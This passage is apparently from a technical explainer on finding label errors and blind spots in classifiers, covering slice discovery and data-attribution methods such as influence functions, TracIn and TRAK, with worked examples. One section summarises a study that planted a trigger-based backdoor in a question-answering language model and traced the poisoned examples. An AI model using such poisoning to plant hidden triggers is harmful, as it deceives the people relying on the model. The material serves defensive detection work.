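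Their own method, the label-swap audit, records which of the model's weights would change most if it trained on an example again, ignoring the overall size of the change. It then finds the other class whose examples have the most similar pattern, relabels the example with that class, and recalculates the pattern. If the example now fits the new class better than it fitted the old one, the audit flags the original label. Memorising a wrong label shrinks the size of the change but leaves much of the pattern in place.

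Li and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 11 sets of noisy image labels, confident learning scored 0.969 and the label-swap audit 0.958, a difference that could be due to chance. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning took about 23 minutes because it had to train four more models. When they moved 40% of the labels in the affected classes to one similar class, the audit was clearly better, scoring 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.919 and 0.691 for confident learning.

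The audit was much weaker on text, averaging 0.723 over nine combinations of text model and data set, though it still beat the other scores that use only the finished model, none of which exceeded 0.58. It also missed many errors between similar classes. In a test with 1,000 species of plants and animals, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had moved to a random species but only 49% of those they had moved to a related one. About 94% of its flags were correct on average in the 11 image tests, so a developer can treat them as good leads, but a small number of flags is not evidence that the labels are clean.

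Larson and Leach provide the most direct evidence on consistent errors in real data. Of the "letter" pages that their reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, and the same confusion appeared in both the training and test pages. The review found that 11.8% of the test labels were wrong or doubtful. The researchers also ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven different models trained on the original labels. It estimated that only 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong. It flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the labels that the review had found wrong or doubtful, and it flagged the fewest of these when using the most accurate model.

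Confident learning probably did poorly because the models had learned the mistaken labelling convention. For example, a placeholder page reading "image not available online" belongs to none of the 16 categories, but 375 of the 494 pages with similar wording had the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 with a different label. Comparing predictions with labels would therefore flag those 11 and miss the 43 wrongly labelled "advertisement". Relabelling could not have corrected pages that fitted no category, but this does not explain the poor result, because confident learning caught the errors that had a correct category about as rarely as the rest.

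### Test labels with the same errors

If the same labeller also labels the test set, the test cannot reveal the blind spot. As calculated earlier, a student with zero recall on the slice agrees with the labeller on 99.95% of the 100,000 messages. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) put the same systematic errors into both training and validation labels, and the models appeared to perform well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong.

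A separate test set does not help if its labels come from the same process. The best published model for Larson and Leach's documents, LayoutLLM, matches 98.8% of the original test labels, or all but about 480. The review found 4,317 erroneous labels in the same test set. LayoutLLM must therefore reproduce at least 3,800 of these errors, or nearly nine in ten.

### Testing the student on reference labels

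Reference labels can come from the people who reviewed the training labels, as long as the developer keeps the reviewed messages and their near-duplicates out of the student's training data. Larson and Leach found that 35% of their test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model could score well partly by remembering training pages.

In the 100,000-message example, a random reference set of 2,000 messages contains about 200 harmful ones, ten of them from the slice. A student that misses all ten and nothing else has an overall recall of 95%, which most developers would consider good. The developer can see the blind spot only by calculating recall separately for each subject.

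Ten messages are enough to show that something is wrong if the student misses all of them, because a student with a true recall of 95% would almost never do so. But a developer who compares many slices will see some bad results by chance. If a student finds 95% of harmful messages in every slice and the developer tests 200 slices with ten harmful messages each, the student will miss three or more messages in about two slices. The developer should therefore test the student on fresh messages from each suspicious slice before concluding that the student has a blind spot there.

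A random reference set is also inefficient for rare slices. Once the label audit or the second labeller has flagged suspicious subjects, the developer can choose reference messages from them directly. These extra messages should not count towards overall accuracy, because they would make hard subjects look more common than they are.

### Grouping the student's errors

When messages come with descriptions such as subject, language or source, a program can calculate the student's error rate for each description and for combinations of them. This method finds only the groups of messages that somebody thought to describe. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a property as suspicious if the error rate is much higher among examples that have it than among examples of the same class that lack it.

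Slice discovery looks for the others by grouping similar examples. A typical method has five steps:

1. Run the student on examples with reference labels, usually one class at a time. To find missed harmful messages, use only the truly harmful ones.
2. Represent each example as a list of numbers, taken from the student's internal features or from another model, so that similar examples have similar numbers.
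3. Often, compress these lists to a few numbers each, which makes the grouping easier.
4. Group the examples by similarity, and in some methods also by how confident the student was in the correct class.
5. Rank the groups by how badly the student does on them, and have a person look for what each group's members have in common.

One rule for ranking groups of messages multiplies each group's error rate by its number of errors. If the student misses all ten messages in a group, that group scores 1.0 × 10 = 10. A group of 200 with 12 misses has more errors but scores only 0.06 × 12 = 0.72, so the reviewer sees the small group first.

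The error rate within such a group can be misleading because the method looks for errors when forming the group. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returned only the misclassified 10%, the classifier would appear to fail on all such photographs. This is another reason to confirm each suspected slice on fresh examples.

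### Recovering planted blind spots

To measure how well slice discovery works, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test with known blind spots. They generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares. Each blind spot was a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square next to text on a grey background. The researchers gave every training image in a blind spot the wrong label and kept the test labels correct. The resulting classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

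The researchers also tried other ways of creating blind spots in 50 additional set-ups. Mislabelling a random half of the slice produced all the intended blind spots in 36 of them, and mislabelling 30% did so in only five. This broadly fits the 50% rule for what a student copies. Leaving the slice out of the training data never lowered recall on it significantly. The classifiers had evidently learned enough from the other squares, though recall might fall on a slice that resembles nothing else in the data.

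Plumb and colleagues then tested four discovery methods, including their own, PlaneSpot. They let each method return up to ten groups of images, and counted a blind spot as found if at least 80% of its images fell into groups in which at least 80% of the images came from that blind spot. In a second experiment, they used photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. There they planted blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in classifiers that detect animals, vehicles or furniture.

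| Method | Blind spots found, generated images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

On photographs, even the best method found fewer than half of the blind spots, despite the easier standard. False leads were less of a problem. In the generated images, where the researchers knew every blind spot, 2% to 9% of the returned groups matched none of them.

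Blind spots were generally harder to find when a classifier had several of them or when they were narrow. A common failure was merging several into one group. The researchers looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map of the images in ten of its worst cases, and in eight of them they could easily see the separate blind spots. A person looking at such a map may therefore find blind spots that the automatic grouping misses.

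The published rates may also be higher than ordinary users would get. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method's settings on set-ups whose blind spots they already knew, which a developer investigating a real student cannot do. In those set-ups, Spotlight found 88% of the blind spots with its best setting and 49% when they halved that setting.

The photographs also show that wrong labels do not always create a blind spot. The classifiers learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 set-ups, even though every training label in the targeted slices was wrong. In the other set-ups, recall on at least one targeted slice stayed within 20 percentage points of recall elsewhere. Even if an audit finds a blind spot in the labels, the student may not have it, so the developer has to test the student as well.

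### Newer methods of slice discovery

Recent work focuses on making the groups easier to understand. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, criticise methods such as Domino for defining groups as regions in a model's internal features, which often match no concept a person would recognise. They also extend slice discovery to models that locate or outline individual objects in an image.

*CASPER* (2026), a work on testing systems built on language models, describes a method called LADDER. It separately averages the features of the images that a classifier gets right and of those it gets wrong, then retrieves sentences that match the difference between the two averages. LADDER does not need people to describe the images first, but it works only for image classifiers.

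*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts concepts with human-readable names and then bases its decision on them. It can distinguish a slice where the model gets a concept wrong from one where it predicts every concept correctly but the combination is rare. This could help a developer choose between correcting labels and collecting more examples. However, the developer needs a suitable list of concepts and has to train an additional model.

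These methods can find only slices that appear in the examples they examine. If no reference message contains a backdoor's trigger, there are no trigger-caused errors to group. Drawing some reference messages from the student's actual use, and from any source an attacker could influence, improves the chance of including the trigger.

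## How data attribution scores training examples

Tests on reference labels can reveal a student's blind spot, but not which training labels caused it. Data attribution estimates which ones did by scoring each training example for its effect on the student's output for a query. In the 100,000-message example, the query could be a harmful message on the affected subject that the student classifies as harmless.

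### Leaving one example out

The scores start from a simple question: how would the student treat the query if the developer had left out one training example? The resulting change is that example's leave-one-out influence. If θ stands for the student's weights after training on all n examples, and θ₋ᵢ for its weights after training on all of them except example i, then

influence of example i = (query's loss with θ₋ᵢ) − (query's loss with θ)

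The query's loss uses its reference label, here "harmful". If an example's influence is positive, removing it from training would raise this loss, so the example helps the student classify the query correctly. An example with a negative influence pushes the student towards misclassifying the query.

The idealised student from earlier gives each harmful message in the slice a probability of being harmful equal to the share labelled "harmful", which is 50/500, or 0.1. Its loss on the query is −log 0.1, or 2.303. Without one of the 450 mislabelled messages, the share would be 50/499 and the loss 2.301, so that message has an influence of −0.002. Each of the 50 correctly labelled messages has an influence of about +0.018, nine times as large in magnitude.

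Leave-one-out influence therefore understates the effect of an error that many examples share. Removing all 450 wrong labels would lower the query's loss by 2.3, to zero, but their separate influences add up to only −0.9. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, similarly note that deleting one of several copies or near-copies of an example probably has no effect, even if together they matter a great deal.

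The larger obstacle is time, because calculating the influence of every message means training 100,000 more students, which would take almost two years at ten minutes each. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied which of about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences taught a small language model its grammar. Training that model once took at least 13 hours on an H100, a fast GPU, so retraining it without each sentence in turn would have taken over 30 million hours. They used an approximation instead, and fitting it and scoring the sentences took about 190 hours on a slower GPU.

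Two training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different students if they start from different random seeds. This variation could easily obscure an influence of −0.002 unless the developer averages over many runs, which adds to the computation required.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a training example. They come from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced them to deep learning.

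The method relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g be the gradient of the query's loss and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on training example i, both at the trained weights θ. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training has minimised the average loss over the n examples, so the gradient of that average is zero at θ.
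2. Give example i a small extra weight ε in the average. The minimum moves to θ + Δ, where the gradient of the new total is zero.
3. Near θ, the gradient of the average loss is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table showing how much each slope changes as each weight moves. The condition in step 2 becomes HΔ + εgᵢ ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹gᵢ, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
4. Removing the example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, which gives Δ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ. The query's loss changes by about g · Δ.

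The estimate is therefore

influence of example i ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the weights in some direction would raise the loss on many of them, removing one example barely moves the student's weights in that direction, so H⁻¹ shrinks the score.

The Hessian of a student with 10 million weights has 100 trillion entries, too many to compute and invert. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product H⁻¹g directly, once per query. Scoring a training example then requires only computing its gradient and taking the dot product with H⁻¹g.

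The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks. Researchers usually add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the result then estimates how the trained model would respond to slightly more or less weight on the example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. This is narrower than estimating the effect of full retraining.

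Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables and a list of corrections. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to about three million.

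### TracIn

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, keeps the training data fixed and tracks how the weights change during training.

A training step on example i with step size η changes the weights by −ηgᵢ, so the query's loss falls by about η(g · gᵢ). Pruthi and colleagues call the example a "proponent" if this product is positive, meaning that the step lowered the query's loss, and an "opponent" if it is negative, meaning that the step raised it.

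Adding up the changes over every step that used the example would give its total effect, but this requires replaying the whole training run. TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead:

score of example i = η₁(g · gᵢ at checkpoint 1) + η₂(g · gᵢ at checkpoint 2) + …

Pruthi and colleagues found checkpoints from periods of rapid improvement more informative than evenly spaced ones, because losses flatten and gradients become small late in training.

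TracIn suits repeated errors better than leave-one-out influence because it scores each of the 450 wrong labels for its own training steps, whether or not the others would have had the same effect. However, its formula assumes plain gradient descent, and developers train most current models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for a related method that also follows the training run.

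### TRAK

TRAK approximates the student with a much simpler model for which leave-one-out influence is easy to estimate. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proceed in five steps:

1. Treat the student as linear in its weights near θ. It then behaves like logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, with each example's gradient serving as its features.
2. Shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the products between gradients.
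3. Apply a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the shortened gradients.
4. Repeat this for several students, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

For a single student, before the averaging and shrinking, the formula is

score of example i = φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

Here φ and φᵢ are the projected gradients of the query and training example i, and Φ is the matrix of projected gradients for all training examples. Each gradient is taken of the log-odds of the example's label, log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the probability that the student gives to that label (cᵢ for training example i). The term (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ plays roughly the same role as the inverse Hessian, and 1 − cᵢ gives more weight to labels that the student has not learned.

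The most accurate earlier methods trained thousands of models on different subsets of the training data and measured the differences. Park and colleagues report that TRAK was about as accurate on an image task and a language task, and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

Two of the steps could work poorly for a blind spot. Park and colleagues use random subsets partly to handle duplicates, since a subset may leave out every copy of an example. But a random half of the 100,000 messages would contain about 225 of the 450 wrong labels and 25 of the 50 correct ones, so every student trained on such a half would have the blind spot. Setting small scores to zero assumes that each prediction depends on only a few training examples, so it could erase the scores of 450 labels that each contribute a little.

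### What scoring costs

Attribution now works on very large models, though usually on a small part of their training data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the speed of several methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four H200 GPUs, but each run scored only 512 short stretches of text.

The compute that gradient methods need grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). In its experiments, EK-FAC took 820 of the 2,426 GPU-hours, although it accounted for only three of the methods. Language model researchers therefore often score only a sample of the examples, as in *Under the Influence* (2026). A small random sample would contain few of the wrong labels that cause a blind spot, as it would in an audit.

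Scoring every label used to train a small student model is usually practical for a developer. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) timed several methods on a language model with a billion weights and 10,000 training conversations. Comparing gradients directly took about 23 minutes, and two more complex methods took about 80 minutes each. At the same rate, scoring 100,000 messages would take between 4 and 14 hours.

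Kachler and colleagues also trained a small text model to imitate the gradient rankings. It scored the same conversations in about two minutes, after four minutes of preparation. It performed significantly worse on kinds of data absent from its training, so its scores for an unusual subset of the data could be inaccurate.

### Three choices behind every score

Two methods can give different rankings even if both are calculated exactly, because they may measure different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences to three choices: the measure of behaviour, the change made to the data, and the assumed retraining process. The table shows these choices for the methods described above.

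| Method | Usual behaviour measure | Change to the data | Imagined retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | any | remove the example | full retraining |
| Influence functions | loss on the query | change the example's weight very slightly | a new minimum close to the current weights |
| TracIn | loss on the query | give the example extra weight | single steps at saved checkpoints |
| Gradient product | loss on the query | give the example extra weight | one step from the final weights |
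| TRAK | log-odds of the correct class | remove the example | retraining of a simplified, linear student |

The behaviour measure is the number to be explained. It has to change smoothly with the weights. Accuracy is unsuitable because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same and occasionally makes it jump. Dai and colleagues used a smooth loss that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the grammatical sentence of a pair. They averaged it over several hundred pairs for each point of grammar, so each training sentence got one score per point. A developer can likewise average the measure over many missed messages, so the result depends less on the wording of any one message.

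With two classes and a single query, the loss and the log-odds give the same gradient-product ranking, because their gradients differ only by a constant factor. With more classes, the choice can matter a lot. Li and colleagues calculated exact influences for a logistic regression that sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes, and found that the ranking changed significantly when they explained the score of the correct class instead of the loss.

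The kind of change being scored matters most when the developer intends to correct labels. Removing one mislabelled message lowers the idealised student's loss on the query by 0.002, as calculated above. Changing its label to "harmful" instead raises the share of correct labels to 51/500 and lowers the loss by 0.020, ten times as much. To estimate the effect of such a change, Koh and Liang replace gᵢ with the difference between the example's new and old gradients.

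The choice of hypothetical training process can change the ranking most of all. In Li and colleagues' logistic regression, the ranking for a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking for a new minimum near the current weights. Which process a developer can study also depends on access. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes developers who can rerun the training, those who have only its checkpoints, and those who have only the finished model. For the last group, the paper proposes measuring how sensitive the model is to an example by training it further with and without that example, subtracting one result from the other, and averaging over several random orders of the data.

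### A calculation by hand

If the student is a logistic regression with two features, its training examples can be scored by hand. The first feature is 1 if a message contains harmful wording, and the second is 1 if it is about the affected subject. A harmful message in the slice is x = (1, 1), and an ordinary harmful message is x = (1, 0). The student multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into p, its probability that the message is harmful (written q earlier).

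With weights of 2.94 for harmful wording and −5.14 for the subject, p is 0.95 for ordinary harmful messages and 0.10 for harmful ones in the slice. The student has learned the blind spot. If y is 1 for the label "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

gradient = (p − y)x

The query is a harmful slice message with its true label, so its gradient is (0.10 − 1) × (1, 1) = (−0.9, −0.9). A slice message that the labeller wrongly marked as harmless has the gradient (0.10 − 0) × (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives

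(−0.9 × 0.1) + (−0.9 × 0.1) = −0.18

The negative sign means that training on this message raises the query's loss and pushes the student towards the error. An ordinary harmful message with the correct label has the gradient (0.95 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.05, 0), and its product with the query's gradient is +0.045. Training on it slightly lowers the query's loss by strengthening the link between harmful wording and the label "harmful".

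The table adds three other kinds of message. Its last column gives the influence-function estimate, using the Hessian for all 100,000 messages. (The model has no constant term, so ordinary harmless messages, with x = (0, 0), contribute nothing.)

| Training message | x | Label | p | Gradient product with the query | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice, harmful, mislabelled | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.0019 |
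| Slice, harmful, correct | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | +1.62 | +0.0169 |
| Slice, harmless, correct | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.006 | −0.005 | −0.0001 |
| Ordinary, harmful, correct | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.95 | +0.045 | +0.000006 |
| Ordinary, harmful, mislabelled | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.95 | −0.855 | −0.0001 |

The 450 mislabelled slice messages have a combined gradient product of 450 × −0.18 = −81, and the 50 correctly labelled ones have 50 × 1.62 = +81. These cancel exactly, so the student's probability for these messages settles at 0.10. Each wrong label has only a small effect, but there are enough of them to keep the probability low.

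The gradient product also ranks an error unrelated to the blind spot too high. An isolated wrong label on an ordinary harmful message scores −0.855, almost five times the magnitude of the score for a wrong label in the slice, because the student gives that label a very low probability, which makes its gradient large. A developer who reviewed the most negative scores first would see such isolated errors before the labels that caused the blind spot.

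The inverse Hessian corrects this. The 9,500 ordinary harmful messages tightly constrain the weight for harmful wording, so one wrong label among them has little effect. Far fewer messages constrain how the student treats the subject, so the mislabelled slice message now scores about 17 times as strongly as the isolated error. Its estimate of −0.0019 is close to the leave-one-out influence of −0.002 calculated earlier, although the derivation assumes that the student has fully minimised its loss, which this one has not.

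A remedy that needs less computation is to divide the gradient product by the lengths of both gradients, so that only their directions affect the score. The score is then −1 for the mislabelled slice message and −0.71 for the isolated error. Kachler and colleagues compare gradients this way for the same reason, and Dai and colleagues combine a similar correction with EK-FAC.

TracIn would add products from earlier checkpoints. At the start of training, with both weights at zero, p is 0.5 for every message. The query's gradient is then (−0.5, −0.5), the mislabelled slice message's gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and their product is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1 at both checkpoints, the message's TracIn score is 0.1 × (−0.5 − 0.18) = −0.068. The isolated error's score is still larger in magnitude, at −0.11, so adding this checkpoint does not solve the problem of large gradients.

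### Why self-influence overlooks a blind spot

A developer who has not found a blind spot has no example from it to use as a query. Self-influence appears to avoid this problem by using each training example, with its training label, as its own query. Koh and Liang used it to find wrong labels, as did Pruthi and colleagues. They reasoned that a wrong label is an outlier, which a model can learn only from that example, so the example should strongly affect its own loss.

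Self-influence makes isolated labelling errors easy to find. In its simplest form, it is the dot product of an example's gradient with itself. An ordinary harmful message with an isolated wrong label has the gradient (0.95, 0), so its self-influence is 0.95², or about 0.90. A correctly labelled message of the same kind scores only 0.0025.

A mislabelled slice message scores only 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, because the student has learned to classify such messages as harmless and its prediction is close to the wrong label. The correctly labelled harmful messages in the slice score 1.62, the highest score. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores would first see 50 correct labels, then any isolated errors, and might never reach the 450 labels responsible for the blind spot. Including the inverse Hessian leaves these three kinds of message in the same order, with scores of about 0.017 for the correct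 slice labels, 0.002 for the isolated errors and 0.0002 for the mislabelled slice messages.

The tests of self-influence did not include this situation. Koh and Liang changed the labels of a random tenth of their training data. Pruthi and colleagues also changed a tenth, replacing each correct label with the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. In both cases, most examples similar to a mislabeled one probably still had correct labels. Self-influence fails on the slice for the same reason that confident learning and area under the margin do.

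Earlier checkpoints sometimes help. If the student learned about harmful wording first and about the subject later, a checkpoint from between the two might give slice messages a p of 0.8. The mislabelled ones would have a self-influence of 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and the correct ones only 0.08. In a CIFAR-10 test by Pruthi and colleagues, an early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one more trucks. But a developer who does not know about the blind spot cannot tell which checkpoint would reveal it, and a student that learned both patterns together would have no such checkpoint.

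### Choosing the query and its label

Attribution therefore needs a query from inside the blind spot. If the query is a correctly classified, ordinary harmful message from outside it, the gradient product is −0.005 for a mislabelled slice message and −0.048 for an isolated error, so the ranking points even more strongly to the isolated error. The average loss over a whole test set has a similar weakness if the slice is only a small part of the set.

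The query also needs a reference label. If the developer used the labeller's answer, "harmless", the query's gradient would be (0.1, 0.1) instead of (−0.9, −0.9). The mislabelled slice messages would then score +0.02 and appear helpful, while the correctly labelled ones would score −0.18 and appear to cause the problem. Self-influence always has this flaw, because it measures each mislabelled message against its own wrong label.

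Koh and Liang showed what a good query can reveal, using a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 who had not, leaving four children among about 20,000 patients. The model then wrongly predicted that many children in the test data would return. The cause was not obvious from its weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

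They then chose one misclassified child at random as the query and calculated how much each training example influenced that prediction. The four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient. The three who had returned pushed the model towards the error, and the one who had not pushed against it. All four labels were correct, so attribution had traced the error to correctly labelled examples. The result was unusually clear because so few examples determined how the model treated children. With 450 wrong labels sharing the effect, no single score would stand out as much, and a developer would have to look for what the highest-ranked messages have in common.

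## Tracing a blind spot to the labels that caused it

Once a developer has confirmed a blind spot, they can use the student's failures as queries for attribution to find the labels responsible and, more usefully, where those labels came from. Individual attribution scores are often too weak to show the source, but adding them up by source can reveal the pattern.

### The procedure

1. Collect confirmed failures as queries. These are messages from the slice that the student gets wrong and that people have checked. A few dozen are better than one.
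2. Choose a behaviour measure that matches the failure. If the student calls threats harmless, a suitable measure is its score for "harmless" on those threats.
3. Score every training example, not just a sample, and rank them from the most responsible for the failure to the least.
4. Read the top of the ranking alongside a random sample of the same size. Relabel both without looking at the scores, and note what the top examples have in common.
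5. Total the scores by labeller, version, date and slice to see where the responsible labels came from.
6. Review labels from the suspected source, then test the conclusion by retraining.

Computing the totals requires a record of which model produced each label, when, and under which instructions. TracIn also needs checkpoints from the training run. Both are hard to recreate later, so the developer should save them even when nothing seems wrong.

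### Matching the measure to the failure

Attribution methods usually explain the loss on the query, so they can miss the labels a developer is looking for. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues compared several measures on scattered wrong labels and on a planted backdoor.

For the scattered errors, they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% of the labels changed at random. The queries were 5,000 other images with verified labels. They ranked the training images by how much each one harmed the correct answers on the queries. The table shows the share of the most harmful 10% that had a wrong label.

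| Method | Loss | Score of the correct class | Correct class's lead over the strongest other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence functions | 65% | 49% | 78% |
| Gradient product | 51% | 39% | 51% |

A random choice would give 20%. Switching TracIn from the loss to the correct class's score raised the number of wrong labels in its top 4,500 from about 2,400 to 3,700. The switch also improved TracIn's ranking at every error rate from 5% to 40% and in all four network designs tested. But it made influence functions worse, so the best measure depends on the method.

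One likely reason for TracIn's improvement is that the gradient of the loss shrinks as the student becomes confident in the right answer. Most of the verified images then contribute almost nothing at later checkpoints, and the few that the student gets wrong dominate the total. The gradient of the class score has no factor that shrinks with confidence in this way.

The measure also determines which kind of error the ranking finds. Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. They gave 500 of the 5,000 training examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. Measures based on the answer ranked the wrong answers highly, while the loss on the explanation ranked them little better than chance. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations.

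### A backdoor in a question-answering model

The backdoor test also used Qwen3-8B and 5,000 ScienceQA examples. In 500 of them, a trigger appeared in one context with a planted wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger in a second context with the correct answer, and the remaining 4,000 had no trigger. The trained model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of new questions with the trigger in the first context. Its accuracy was about 94% on questions without the trigger and on those with the trigger in the second context.

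The researchers measured each ranking by its average precision. To calculate it, they went down the list, noted the share of examples so far that were poisoned each time they reached a poisoned one, and averaged those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.10. LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models, compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths.

| Method | Loss on the whole response | Loss on the explanation | Score of the planted answer | Planted answer's lead over the strongest other choice |
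|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gradient product | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The loss on the whole response worked poorly because it averaged over every word, while the poisoned examples kept their original explanations and differed only in the final answer. With the planted answer's score as the measure, 95% of TracIn's top 250 examples and 84% of its top 500 were poisoned. The other three gradient methods did no better than chance with either loss and about twice as well as chance with the answer-based measures.

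Removing the 500 examples TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary questions. Removing all 500 poisoned examples instead lowered it to 5.0%. TracIn's top 500 had missed about 80 of the poisoned examples, evidently too few for the retrained model to learn the backdoor.

This test is closer to a blind spot than the CIFAR-10 test with random errors, where most similar images still had the right label. Here the wrong answers were concentrated on one recognisable kind of question, and the model learned them as a rule while staying accurate elsewhere. The ranking also had to separate the poisoned examples from harmless ones that had the same trigger but a correct answer. Comparing internal features failed at this, placing 21% of the harmless examples in the top tenth, about twice as many as a random ranking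 would. TracIn with the planted answer's score placed only 0.1% of them there.

The backdoor was still easier to trace than the blind spot in the 100,000 messages would be. Poisoned examples made up 10% of its training data, while wrong labels make up only 0.45% of the messages. The researchers also knew how many examples they had poisoned and removed exactly that many. A developer wouldn't know the number and would have to decide where to stop, for instance by relabelling in batches down the ranking until few errors remain.

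TracIn's advantage also varied between models. Its average precision with the planted answer's score was 0.86 on Google's Gemma 2 but 0.46 on Llama 3.1, where the backdoor was weaker. On Llama 3.1, the other gradient methods scored 0.41 to 0.45. Comparing internal features scored 0.63, although its results varied a lot between runs.

### Pairing the query with the wrong answer

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing the wrong query or the wrong answer to explain. TracIn's average precision was 0.87 when the questions contained the trigger and it explained the score of the planted answer. It fell to 0.06 when they kept the same questions but had TracIn explain the score of the correct answer. The lowest possible value for 500 poisoned examples among 5,000 is about 0.05, so nearly all the poisoned examples were at the bottom of the ranking.

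A developer can therefore explain either the wrong answer or the correct one, but the choice determines which end of the ranking holds the suspect examples. Suspect examples are those that raise the score of the wrong answer or lower the score of the correct one. They also raise the loss on the reference label, the measure used in the earlier calculations.

When the questions lacked the trigger, no method exceeded an average precision of 0.31 with any measure, because the model did not show the backdoor on those questions. A developer who has not found real failures cannot make up for that by changing the measure.

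### Scores that change between training runs

A ranking from one training run may not hold for another. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. One image's score dropped sharply when the network saw that image later.

Averaging over many runs helps, but it can hide how consistent an effect is. In Panda and colleagues' example, removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who retrains once would probably see an improvement only from removing the first.

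They therefore define influence as how easily somebody could tell, from the trained models' behaviour, whether an example was in the training data. Imagine many runs with the example and many without it, and a cut-off on the behaviour measure that separates the two groups. Let α be the share of runs with the example that fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, and β the share of runs without it that do. Then

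influence = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the cut-off is no better than guessing, α and β are both 50% and the influence is 0. If both are 16%, the influence is about 2, meaning the averages of the two groups are two standard deviations apart. A plus or minus sign shows the direction of the effect.

Hundreds of retrainings would take too much compute, so f-INE uses the checkpoints of one run and trains a second copy of the model alongside it to remove trends. At each checkpoint, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one with the example and one without. It then tries every cut-off between the two sets of results and keeps the influence with the largest magnitude. With few checkpoints, keeping the largest value could exaggerate small differences.

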